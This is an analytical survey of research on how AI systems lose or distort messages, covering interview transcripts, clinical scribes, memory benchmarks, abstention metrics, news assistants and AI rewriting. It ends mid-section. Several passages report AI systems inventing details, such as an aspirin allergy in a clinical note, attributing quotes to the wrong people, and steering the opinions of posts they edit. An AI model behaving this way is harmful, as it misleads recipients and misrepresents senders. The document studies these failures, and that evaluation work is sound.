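Even if an AI asks sensible questions and records every word, the transcript may not contain what a recipient later needs. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested this with 46 adults in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. Each person spent about an hour typing answers to an AI interviewer. It asked ten open questions about preset areas of psychology, then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. The participants also answered 25 dilemmas, each a choice between competing values or obligations with no correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 then tried to predict each person's choices from the interview.

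Su and colleagues compared these predictions with two baselines that used no interview: GPT-5's guess at how an ordinary person would answer, and the most common answer among the other participants.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the others | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten core answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the full transcript | 40.0% |
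| GPT-5 with the interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

The interviews gave no reliable advantage, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. Tailoring the follow-up questions to each person didn't help either. Among 26 people who answered both kinds, accuracy was 40.2% with tailored questions and 39.4% with four fixed ones.

To find out where information was lost, Su and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audit the 453 wrong predictions that GPT-5 made from full transcripts on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of cases, Claude found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. GPT-5 overlooked useful evidence in 4% of cases, failed to combine evidence from different parts of the interview in another 4%, and drew the wrong conclusion from a relevant passage in 7%. In most cases, therefore, the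 information was lost before GPT-5 read the transcript, so a better reader couldn't have recovered it.

An auditor who knows the right answer may be biased by hindsight, so Claude also did a blind audit in which it saw only the transcript and the dilemma. It found relevant evidence for 52% of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation for only nine. Where it found evidence, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, whereas the most common answer among the other participants matched it 48% of the time in the same cases. A model from another company reached similar conclusions when it repeated both audits, but no person checked the labels.

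The interviews conveyed something about personality. With two guesses at a participant's Myers–Briggs type, a popular personality category, GPT-5 was right 33% of the time using the core answers alone and 54% of the time when it also had the tailored follow-ups. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the types were self-reported and the follow-ups barely improved predictions of the Big Five traits, which psychologists use more widely.

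The study shows the risk of using an interview to answer questions it didn't cover, as an AI double of a manager or professor might. It doesn't show an AI losing part of an intended message, because none of the participants was trying to tell anyone how they would resolve the dilemmas. The same risk can arise with a shipment. If an AI asks the engineer about their general approach to quality and the engineer says, "I'm careful, but I hate letting clients down," even an exact transcript doesn't tell the manager whether to ship if the client objects.

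Su and colleagues recommend asking people about short scenarios that resemble the decisions in question. Their fixed follow-up questions partly did this, for example by asking about a time when the person broke a rule, but they didn't improve the predictions. For a message with a known purpose, the AI can ask about the decision itself, with a question such as "What should the manager do if the client objects?"

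### Notes checked against a recording

AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the clinical notes, are a better test of how accurately an AI records what people say. A scribe doesn't choose the questions, so a recording contains everything it had to work with. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. They compared the notes with human-checked transcripts, and four doctors rated the severity of each error.

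Omissions made up 84% of the errors, while inaccuracies and invented content made up about 8% each. The doctors considered only 5% of omissions serious, compared with 18% of inaccuracies and 19% of inventions. But omissions were so common that they accounted for 60% of all serious errors. The scribes wrote notes of similar length for a five-minute consultation and an eleven-minute one, which suggests that the product's design determined how much the scribes kept.

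A larger and more recent audit found a different mix of errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched for possible errors, then Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 tried to refute each one, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31% of the notes. Of the surviving findings, 33% were alterations, 29% were additions and 23% were omissions, and the rest were misplaced or unclassified. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

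Many of the errors changed what a later reader would believe had happened. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. One also recorded a heart test as done when the clinician had only planned it, much as a relay might report a hold that the engineer had only requested. When a clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately replaced it with a wrist brace, two products recorded the splint as fitted. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes how software that confuses the speakers can record a clinician's question as a fact about the patient.

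The scribes also filled gaps with invented details, and these were more harmful than the guesses on the psychiatric forms. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible in the recording, and one scribe entered an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold a drug that the patient urgently needed. Some invented names and dates would be less likely in a clinic, where the software may have access to the patient's file. With those errors excluded, 25% of the notes still contained a failure.

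The two audits used different products and consultations, but they also used different standards for what counts as an error, and that alone can change the error rate greatly. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 possible errors again, it upheld 9% under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Their omission count under the strict method is probably too low because model judges have trouble detecting omissions, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

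The results are closer together when studies count notes with errors rather than individual errors. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15% of notes. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians judged 356 drafts of their own notes, and Fox and colleagues report that 18% had accidental omissions. The physicians knew what they had wanted the notes to include, but had to remember what was said.

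The same AI scribe can look reliable or unreliable depending on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one invention.

Clinicians' own notes often disagree with the conversation, so they are a flawed reference for what the clinician wanted to record. In the audit for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, models compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found material discrepancies in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A scribe scored against such notes would lose marks for recording the consultation correctly wherever the clinician's note was wrong.

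Some apparent discrepancies arise because nobody said the information aloud. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) therefore separates statements in a therapist's note that the transcript supports from those based on watching and handling the patient, measurements, the patient's chart or clinical judgement. An AI that only listens can't capture the second group. Likewise, an engineer looking at a cracked seal during an interview may never mention the crack, and the AI will miss it unless it asks what the engineer can see.

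## How well a message is stored and used to answer questions

An AI intermediary can interview a sender well and still lose the message afterwards, either when software converts the transcript into a searchable form or when a model answers the recipient from the search results.

### Summaries, lists and records

Suppose the engineer tells the AI, "Three of 40 units failed. Priya in the lab thinks it's the seal, but I'm not convinced. Hold the shipment until Thursday unless the client objects." The AI could store this in several forms.

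| Stored form | What the AI might store | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Three of 40 units failed, probably because of the seal, so the shipment should wait until Thursday." | The exception, and the disagreement about the seal |
| List of facts | "Three of 40 units failed." "Priya suspects the seal." "Hold the shipment until Thursday." "The client may object." | The engineer's doubt, and the connection between an objection and the hold |
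| Structured record | Failures: 3 of 40. Cause: seal. Action: hold. End date: Thursday. | Anything without a field, here Priya, the doubt and the exception |
| Graph | Seal → caused → failures. Engineer → requested → hold. | Conditions and doubts that apply to a whole relationship |

The word "probably" in the summary blends Priya's suspicion with the engineer's scepticism into a view that neither holds. The list is easier to search and check, but it separates the exception from the instruction. If a search returns "Hold the shipment until Thursday" without "The client may object", the manager gets an unconditional order. Storing a condition in the same unit as the statement it limits is therefore safer.

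In a structured record, an empty field for the client's response could mean that nobody asked, that the engineer didn't know, or that the software dropped the answer. A graph stores people and things as points and relationships as links between them, which helps when an answer combines information from several conversations. But an exception such as "unless the client objects" qualifies a link, so the designer has to provide a place to store it.

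None of these losses is inevitable. A designer can give every unit a place for its conditions, its degree of certainty and the person who holds the view. It also helps to mark whether the sender said something or the AI inferred or suggested it. For example, if the AI asks "Should someone warn the client?" and the engineer changes the subject, a stored instruction to warn the client comes only from the AI.

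### Links back to the sender's words

Each stored unit can include a link to the part of the transcript it came from. A manager who reads "Cause: seal" could open the link and find that the engineer wasn't convinced. LAAC proposes such links to expose claims the sender never made.

An evaluator should check that each unit links to a real passage, that the passage supports the unit, and that it includes enough of the surrounding text. A link from "hold the shipment until Thursday" to exactly those five words passes the first two checks but leaves out the exception that follows. Linking to the engineer's whole turn would fix this. To find omissions, the evaluator can look for passages that no unit links to.

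The software should also link each inference to the information it is based on. For example, "7.5% failed" should link to the count of three in 40 and be labeled as a calculation. When the engineer changes an instruction, the software should keep the old version and its date, so that a manager who heard "Thursday" on Monday can see why the answer is different on Wednesday.

### HaluMem scores each stage separately

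*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) tests memory systems, which are programs that store what a user tells an AI assistant for use in later conversations. The user is usually both the sender and the person who benefits, so this isn't quite the same as carrying a message to somebody else. But the software performs similar steps. It extracts memories from a conversation, updates them when something changes, retrieves the relevant ones and answers questions.

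Chen and colleagues invented 20 users, gave each one a profile and a series of life events, listed the memories that each event should leave, and only then generated conversations to fit. The test has 3,467 questions and 14,948 reference memories. Of these memories, 3,122 change an earlier one and 2,648 are distractors, which are plausible falsehoods that the assistant mentions and the user doesn't confirm. In one example, the user's friends are Linda and Joseph, but the assistant recalls support from "Linda and Mark", and a faulty system stores Mark.

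The Medium version has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The Long version adds unrelated material, such as maths problems, to reach about a million tokens. Eight annotators reviewed items from 700 conversations and judged 95.7% of them correct.

For extraction, recall is the share of reference memories that the system extracted correctly. Weighted recall takes account of importance and gives half marks for partial extraction:

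weighted recall = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the importance of memory i, and sᵢ is 1 if the system extracted it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. Accuracy is the average score of everything the system stored. Target precision (P) is the average score of only the stored memories that match a reference memory. An F1 score combines target precision with recall (R): F1 = 2RP/(R + P). False memory resistance is the share of distractors that the system didn't store.

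Each required update and each answer counts as correct, wrong or missed. An answer is missed when the system can't give it because it lacks the needed memory.

The researchers tested Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory, Zep, and the standard and graph versions of Mem0. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote answers from the memories each system retrieved and also graded those answers. Each cell in this table gives the percentage for Medium, then for Long. Zep has no extraction scores because its interface doesn't provide all the memories from a conversation.

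| System | Recall | Accuracy | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43 / 3 | 61 / 46 | 57 / 88 | 26 / 1 | 53 / 28 | 19 / 17 | 28 / 55 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43 / 2 | 62 / 41 | 56 / 88 | 25 / 1 | 55 / 32 | 19 / 22 | 26 / 46 |
| Memobase | 15 / 6 | 32 / 26 | 81 / 85 | 5 / 4 | 35 / 34 | 30 / 29 | 35 / 37 |
| MemOS | 74 / 82 | 60 / 44 | 45 / 29 | 62 / 65 | 67 / 64 | 15 / 17 | 18 / 19 |
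| Supermemory | 42 / 53 | 61 / 30 | 52 / 37 | 16 / 17 | 54 / 54 | 22 / 22 | 24 / 24 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47 / 37 | 55 / 50 | 22 / 23 | 23 / 27 |

Extraction was the main bottleneck. Four of the five systems with extraction scores stored fewer than half of the reference memories on Medium. A system can't update a memory it never stored, and every system except MemOS missed more than half of the updates. Storing memories in a graph made little difference to Mem0 on Medium, where its two versions scored within two percentage points of each other on every measure in the table.

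Wrong updates never exceeded 1.2% of the total, partly because most systems attempted so few updates. On Medium, about 10% of the updates Memobase made were wrong, compared with less than 1% for MemOS.

MemOS had the best recall but stored nearly 72,000 memories on Medium, almost five times as many as the reference contains. It stored 55% of the distractors on Medium and 71% on Long. A memory system that keeps nearly everything will preserve more of what the sender said, but also more of what the AI said to the sender. Target precision, which stayed between 82% and 92% for all the systems, doesn't reveal this problem because it leaves out stored memories that match nothing in the reference.

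Weighted recall was higher than plain recall for every system (for example, 65% against 43% for Mem0 on Medium). Chen and colleagues conclude that the systems prioritise important memories. They may be right, but weighted recall also gives half marks for partial extraction, so the two figures would differ even if every memory had the same weight.

On Long, Mem0 kept only 3% of the reference memories but still answered 28% of the questions correctly. The mix of questions explains much of this. For 828 of the 3,467 questions, the correct response is that the user never mentioned the subject, so a system that stored nothing and always gave that response would get about 24%. The systems did relatively well on these questions and on those containing a false premise. They did worst when they had to combine several memories, follow a change over time or apply a known preference to a new situation.

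Several members of the HaluMem team also developed MemOS, the top scorer, so an independent repeat would be worthwhile. The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Memobase's interface limits retrieved text by length, and the researchers allowed it 500 tokens per question, while they retrieved 20 memories from most of the other systems. Using GPT-4o for both answering and grading is another weakness. The scores describe the 2025 versions of these products, which their developers may have improved since.

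### One wrong answer from two different faults

Suppose that on Monday the engineer asks for a hold until Thursday, and on Tuesday changes this to Friday. On Wednesday the manager asks two AI systems when the hold ends. Both answer "Thursday".

| Step | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction on Monday | Stores "Thursday" | Stores "Thursday" |
| Updating on Tuesday | Leaves "Thursday" in place | Stores "Friday" and keeps "Thursday" as an old version |
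| Retrieval on Wednesday | Finds "Thursday" | Finds the old version |
| Answer | "Thursday" | "Thursday" |

Both systems score zero on an end-to-end test. When each stage is scored separately, both get full marks for extraction, but System A scores 0/1 for updating and System B scores 1/1. System A needs to recognise corrections, while System B needs to stop treating an old version as current. A better answering model would not help either system, because neither system's search finds "Friday".

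HaluMem would distinguish these two systems, but it wouldn't show where System B went wrong after the update. Chen and colleagues don't score retrieval separately because it rarely involves a model generating text. Retrieval can still lose a message by finding the wrong part of it. It can also affect the updating score. The evaluators look for each change among the ten most relevant memories, so if the search misses an updated memory, the system may appear not to have updated it.

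An evaluator can tell retrieval errors from answering errors by saving the search results. If the correct day, "Friday", is missing from them, retrieval failed. If it is there and the answer is still "Thursday", the answering model made the error. The evaluator can then give that model only the correct entry. If it now answers correctly, the other results may have caused the error.

### When to answer and when to decline

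A good answering model uses what the search found when it contains the answer and declines when it doesn't. These need separate measures:

accuracy = correct answers to answerable questions / all answerable questions

invention rate = invented answers to unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions

A single average over answerable and unanswerable questions depends heavily on the mix of the two. The table shows the share of 100 questions that three hypothetical systems handle correctly. The first always declines to answer. The second never declines and answers 95% of the answerable questions correctly. The third is more careful, with an accuracy of 80% and an invention rate of 10%.

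| System | 90 answerable, 10 unanswerable | 50 of each | 10 answerable, 90 unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Never declines | 85.5% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| Careful | 81% | 85% | 89% |

The system that never declines ranks first when most questions are answerable, and the system that never answers ranks first when most are not. *GRACE* (2026), which trains models to answer from evidence or decline, also reports balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of question equal weight, as in the middle column. This removes the advantage of always answering or never answering, but it still combines two errors with different consequences. A balanced score of 85% could mean 80% accuracy on answerable questions and invented answers to 10% of unanswerable ones, or 90% accuracy and 20% invented answers.

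The same problem occurs with real models. In Roig's test, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B had overall scores within a point of each other, but their invention rates were 15% and 23%. The test behind these figures used one kind of hardware, 32,000 tokens of documents and a temperature of zero. Roig, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza, also scores questions about a single document separately from those that require counting or comparing facts across several. "Which shipments are on hold?" is a question of the second kind, and a system can read every message correctly but still omit a shipment from its answer.

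How much a recipient should value a refusal depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes models that learn to respond to a stated reward, c, for declining to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds c. A manager deciding whether to release faulty equipment might set c at 0.95, while someone looking up a colleague's lunch order might set it at 0.3.

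A model's confidence in its answer isn't enough to make this choice, though. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examines five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their ordinary confidence scores distinguished correct answers from wrong ones but barely distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The questions tested general knowledge, so the result may not fully apply to a stored message.

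A model is more likely to guess at an unanswerable question when the search returns something related, such as last month's shipping instructions, than when it returns something unrelated, such as a cafeteria menu. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found this pattern with legal documents. Models generally declined when the passages were off topic, but passages on the right topic that lacked the answer led them to give unsupported replies. Adding irrelevant text to passages that did contain the answer lowered performance by only two to three percentage points. A test that uses absurd or unrelated questions will therefore make an AI intermediary look safer than it is.

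Evaluators can make harder tests by deleting one fact and asking the same question again. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does this with language puzzles, removing a single example from each solvable puzzle to make an unsolvable version. In the shipment example, the evaluator could ask "What happens if the client objects?" with the exception in the record and then without it. A model that gives the same answer both times is guessing or using information from somewhere else.

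Evaluators also have to decide which questions count as answerable. In GRACE, this depends on whether the search found the necessary passages, while in the LAAC trial it depended on what was in the record. Both rules are fair to the answering model but hide information lost before the model answers, so an end-to-end test should count a question as answerable if the sender's message contains the answer.

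### Answers from a document and answers from memory

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, gives the model a document, while some other factuality tests rely on what a model learned in training. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has 1,719 examples, 860 public and 859 private, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Each example combines a document with a request for a long answer, such as a summary or a rewrite. Judge models first decide whether a response properly addresses the request, which prevents a model from scoring well with a short, evasive reply. They then check whether the document supports the response. Gemini 2.0 Flash led an early leaderboard with 83.6%.

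*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduces a second version of FACTS Grounding with the same prompts but newer judges, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The prompt writers were told to avoid questions about tone or an author's intent. This makes the answers easier to grade, but it excludes much of what matters in a message. A model could score well on FACTS Grounding and still mistake the engineer's request for a report, or miss the refusal in "I've got a class at noon".

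AA-Omniscience, by contrast, consists of factual questions with no accompanying document. Its prompt lets a model answer or abstain, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports using that prompt to create examples that teach models when to abstain. This kind of test measures a model's factual knowledge and whether it recognises the limits of that knowledge. A model with little factual knowledge could still relay the engineer's message perfectly, since everything it needs is in the record.

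A model's knowledge from training can reduce fidelity, since even a correct fact is an addition if the sender never supplied it. GRACE deals with this by marking a response wrong if it fails to warn that the evidence is insufficient, even when the model guesses correctly.

### Whose claim it is, and how certain

An answer can contain only facts from the supplied documents and still misrepresent who believes them. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, including news articles and court filings. They asked five questions, from broad to very specific, and varied the number of documents. They tested Google's NotebookLM and Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025, and ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August.

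Twelve of the 40 responses contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages for its claims. The models rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they presented one person's opinion as fact. For example, they stated a senator's view of TikTok's dangers from a hearing as if it were undisputed. They also made claims about a document's purpose or audience that its text didn't support.

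The models sometimes kept the doubt in a message but left out whose doubt it was. A phrase such as "is seen as" signals an opinion without identifying whose. If an AI intermediary reports that "the seal is thought to be faulty", the manager can't tell that Priya and the engineer disagree. Evaluators should therefore check separately for the degree of certainty and for who holds the view.

NotebookLM's lower rate of unsupported statements suggests that citations help, but the evidence is weak. Two of its 15 responses contained unsupported statements (95% Wilson interval 4% to 38%). The interval for the other two tools combined is 23% to 59%, so the intervals overlap. The tools also used different models and handled documents differently, and one researcher did all the marking.

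### How AI assistants relay the news

The largest study of source confusion is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In 14 languages, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the responses in late May and early June 2025. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

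Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. They found a significant issue in 45% of them and at least some issue in 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

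Gemini raises the total considerably, and the rate for the other three assistants together is about 34%. Gemini's main problem was sourcing rather than accuracy. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18–22% of its responses, but 42% of Gemini's responses contained no direct link to a source. In 54%, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources. For example, it credited statements about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, Canada's public broadcaster, without linking to any CBC articles. The EBU and BBC suggest that the request to use a particular broadcaster may have prompted this. If so, the rate might be lower for ordinary questions.

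Context was a significant problem in 14% of responses, and confusion of opinion with fact in 6%. Many of the news questions had simple factual answers, such as where the World Cup would take place, so the second figure may be less reassuring than it seems beside Hagar and colleagues' findings. Apart from sourcing, the worst results were for questions about fast-moving or disputed subjects. For example, 48% of responses about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues.

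Direct quotations are a good test of whether an assistant preserves someone's words, because they can be checked word for word against the source. Of the 1,053 responses that contained one, 12% had significant problems with it. A union leader had said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", but Perplexity put "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" in quotation marks. The content is nearly the same, but the anger is weaker and the words aren't the speaker's. In another case, ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal to President Zelensky, although its source named the right person. An AI intermediary that holds messages from several colleagues could make the same mistake.

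The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added. Most of the questions had answers, so a low refusal rate isn't a fault in itself. But some assistants drew conclusions from missing information. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

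Some citations linked to pages that didn't contain the claim, and others to pages that didn't exist. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called the first kind "ceremonial citations". Such citations are a reason to test the links in a stored record instead of just counting them.

The share of BBC-assessed responses with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The first round used some paid versions and the second only free ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate changes in the models. The reviewers also worked for organisations with a stake in the outcome, since the report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content.

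The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and no newer round appears to have followed by December. During the study, ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, so the percentages don't describe the assistants' current models. The assistants also chose their own sources, so a bad answer could come from a poor search or from misreading a good article. Repeating the questions with the same articles supplied to every assistant would separate these two causes.

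## What changes when AI writes or reads a message

An AI that writes or rewrites a message can keep every fact and still change the sender's position, or how firmly the sender seems to hold it. The sender may notice the change on rereading the text, but a recipient who sees only the finished version has nothing to compare it with.

### Essays written with and without a chatbot

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used the model lightly or not at all, meaning that it wrote less than 40% of their text. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

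GPT-4o then judged whether each essay was for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would become about 51%.

The effect also isn't purely randomised, because participants were randomly given access to the model but chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale, so the heavy users may have differed in other ways too.

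Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the model caused the whole increase and the light users wrote much as they would have without it, the share of neutral essays would be about 34% higher among the 55 than among the 45. If the increase came entirely from which people chose to rely on the model, the two groups would have similar shares.

The experiment also has no record of what each person meant to say. The questionnaire beforehand covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not views on money and happiness, so some of the neutral essays may have been faithful to what their writers thought. The participants' ratings of their own essays are better evidence. Compared with the group without AI, heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied. An AI intermediary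 can therefore get good satisfaction scores even when users feel the text isn't in their own voice.

### Human and model revisions of the same essays

In a second study, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection by using existing essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 university students had each drafted an essay about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's own.

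The models changed the drafts far more than the students did. One measure compares how often each word appears in two texts, and is zero when the proportions are identical. The students' revisions differed from their drafts by about 0.2 to 0.3. When the researchers asked for a general revision, Claude's versions differed by 0.48 on average, and GPT-5-mini's differed by nearly three times as much as the students'. The models also cut the share of pronouns by 40–60%, while the students rarely changed the share of any part of speech by more than 5%. In a map of the texts' embeddings, the models' revisions mostly moved in the same direction, while the students' revisions moved in many.

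An AI can change an argument even when it is asked to correct grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because their advantages didn't outweigh their drawbacks. Claude's edit gave the opposite reason, that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which no longer supported the conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country wouldn't be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

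Abdulhai and colleagues call such changes frequent but don't count them. Their embedding measurements suggest that most grammar edits were much milder than the other revisions. The average shift was between about 0.01 and 0.05 for grammar edits, compared with 0.2 to 0.35 for edits labeled "minimal". That label is misleading, because the prompt was to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length. The large changes that resulted are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a sender asks for light edits.

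The expert comments may also explain part of the shift in the grammar edits. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that received them had conflicting instructions. Measured with one embedding model, the shift in Gemini's grammar edits was 0.012 without the comments and 0.033 with them.

Vague instructions cause similar problems in peer review. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes a review that a model was asked only to polish, but the model added new information. The prompt didn't explicitly tell it to preserve the content.

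Editing seems to preserve an author's style better than drafting from scratch. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, analysed 273,420 edits that three open-weight models made to human texts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple classifier they trained on 14 measures of style scored 0.98 at telling edited texts from fully generated ones, but only 0.80 at telling them from human writing. The edits did leave traces, because a detector that used the text itself scored 0.97 at telling edited texts from human writing. These scores don't measure meaning, so Claude's edit of the student's conclusion could pass as the student's style and still give the wrong reason.

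### What an instruction to preserve voice protects

A sender can ask the AI to keep their voice. Van Nuenen (2026) tested how much this helps in *Voice Under Revision* by having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories in March 2026. One prompt asked the models to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and a third simply to rewrite it.

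The study tracked 13 markers of style, such as contractions, commas and first-person pronouns. For each marker, van Nuenen divided the average change by the standard deviation to get a measure called Cohen's d. Researchers conventionally call a value of 0.8 large.

| Model | Average change, "improve" | Average change, "preserve voice" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 38% |
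| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 33% |
| All three | 1.11 | 0.76 | 32% |

The instruction helped every model, but the choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without the instruction than Claude or Gemini did with it.

The instruction reduced some changes much more than others. The increases in emotional words and word length fell by about 55%, and on average the models stopped removing contractions. The drop in clauses about what people did or saw almost disappeared. But the loss of first-person pronouns and small words such as "the" and "of" shrank by only 10–15%. Van Nuenen suggests that the instruction limits what models add more effectively than what they remove.

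Words such as "because" and "therefore" also kept getting rarer, and losing them can change a message's content as well as its style. If an engineer writes "hold the shipment because three units failed", and an AI splits this into two sentences without the "because", the manager may not realise that the failures are the reason for the hold.

An instruction to preserve the author's voice can even encourage additions. In one story, the author noticed that a stranger online had taken an insulting name and messaged them to ask whether they were all right. Claude, given this instruction, set the scene "one evening" and added "Something inside me shifted." The author had not mentioned the time of day or this feeling.

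Van Nuenen concludes that the rewrites mainly changed form, because their embedding similarity to the originals averaged between 0.84 and 0.90. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, but concluded that AI revision changes meaning. Van Nuenen's baseline was unrelated pairs of texts, which scored 0.22, while Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' revisions with people's. Neither study counted content units, and embedding similarity can stay high even when a rewrite reverses a reason given in the original.

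Findings also differ on how AI rewriting changes style. Van Nuenen found that small grammatical words became less common after rewriting, while Shan and colleagues found that they became more common relative to content words. The studies used different models, texts and instructions, so neither pattern applies to all AI editing.

Senders who edit an AI draft recover only part of their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants' edits brought AI drafts closer to their unaided writing, but the edited text still resembled AI writing more than their own.

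### Opinions in edited posts

Senders will usually mind if a rewrite changes the opinion they expressed, though they may not mind a change of style. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's Twitter posts about contested topics, with explicit instructions to preserve the voice and meaning. Software then scored the opinion in each version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

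The models often pushed opinions in one direction. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of posts against feminism into posts that the software classified as in favour, but made the opposite change in only 0.4% of posts. On atheism, it turned 19% of supportive posts into opposing ones and about 1% of opposing posts into supportive ones. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna did better, reversing 19% of the posts against feminism and fewer than 4% of the posts on either side of atheism.

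These rates depend on the software that scores the opinions. It correctly classified about 82% of the original posts on feminism, and Tsirtsis and colleagues used only posts it had classified correctly. If a model removes insults from a hostile post, the software may classify the remaining text as supportive even if a person wouldn't. Senders would also probably reject an edit that reversed their view. The researchers therefore left the reversals out of their main analysis, and still found a consistent shift on most topics.

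A model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict how it will edit. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts about it in the other direction.

AI can also introduce a slant when it helps the recipient read a message. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the chatbot Grok supplies context. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature for posts about abortion, using X's published instructions. Grok's context supported the post's position more often when the post opposed abortion than when it supported abortion rights. They traced the difference to one of X's guidelines for the feature. The recipient sees the sender's exact words, but the added context may still change how they understand them.

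### Writing a stance and reading it back

The stance test by Liu and colleagues measures writing and reading together. One model call (the writer) argues for one of the five stances, and another (the reader) picks the stance it finds in the argument. The writer has up to 100 words and can't name the stance.

They repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 debate propositions, producing 56,000 arguments per model. They tested nine models between January and March 2026.

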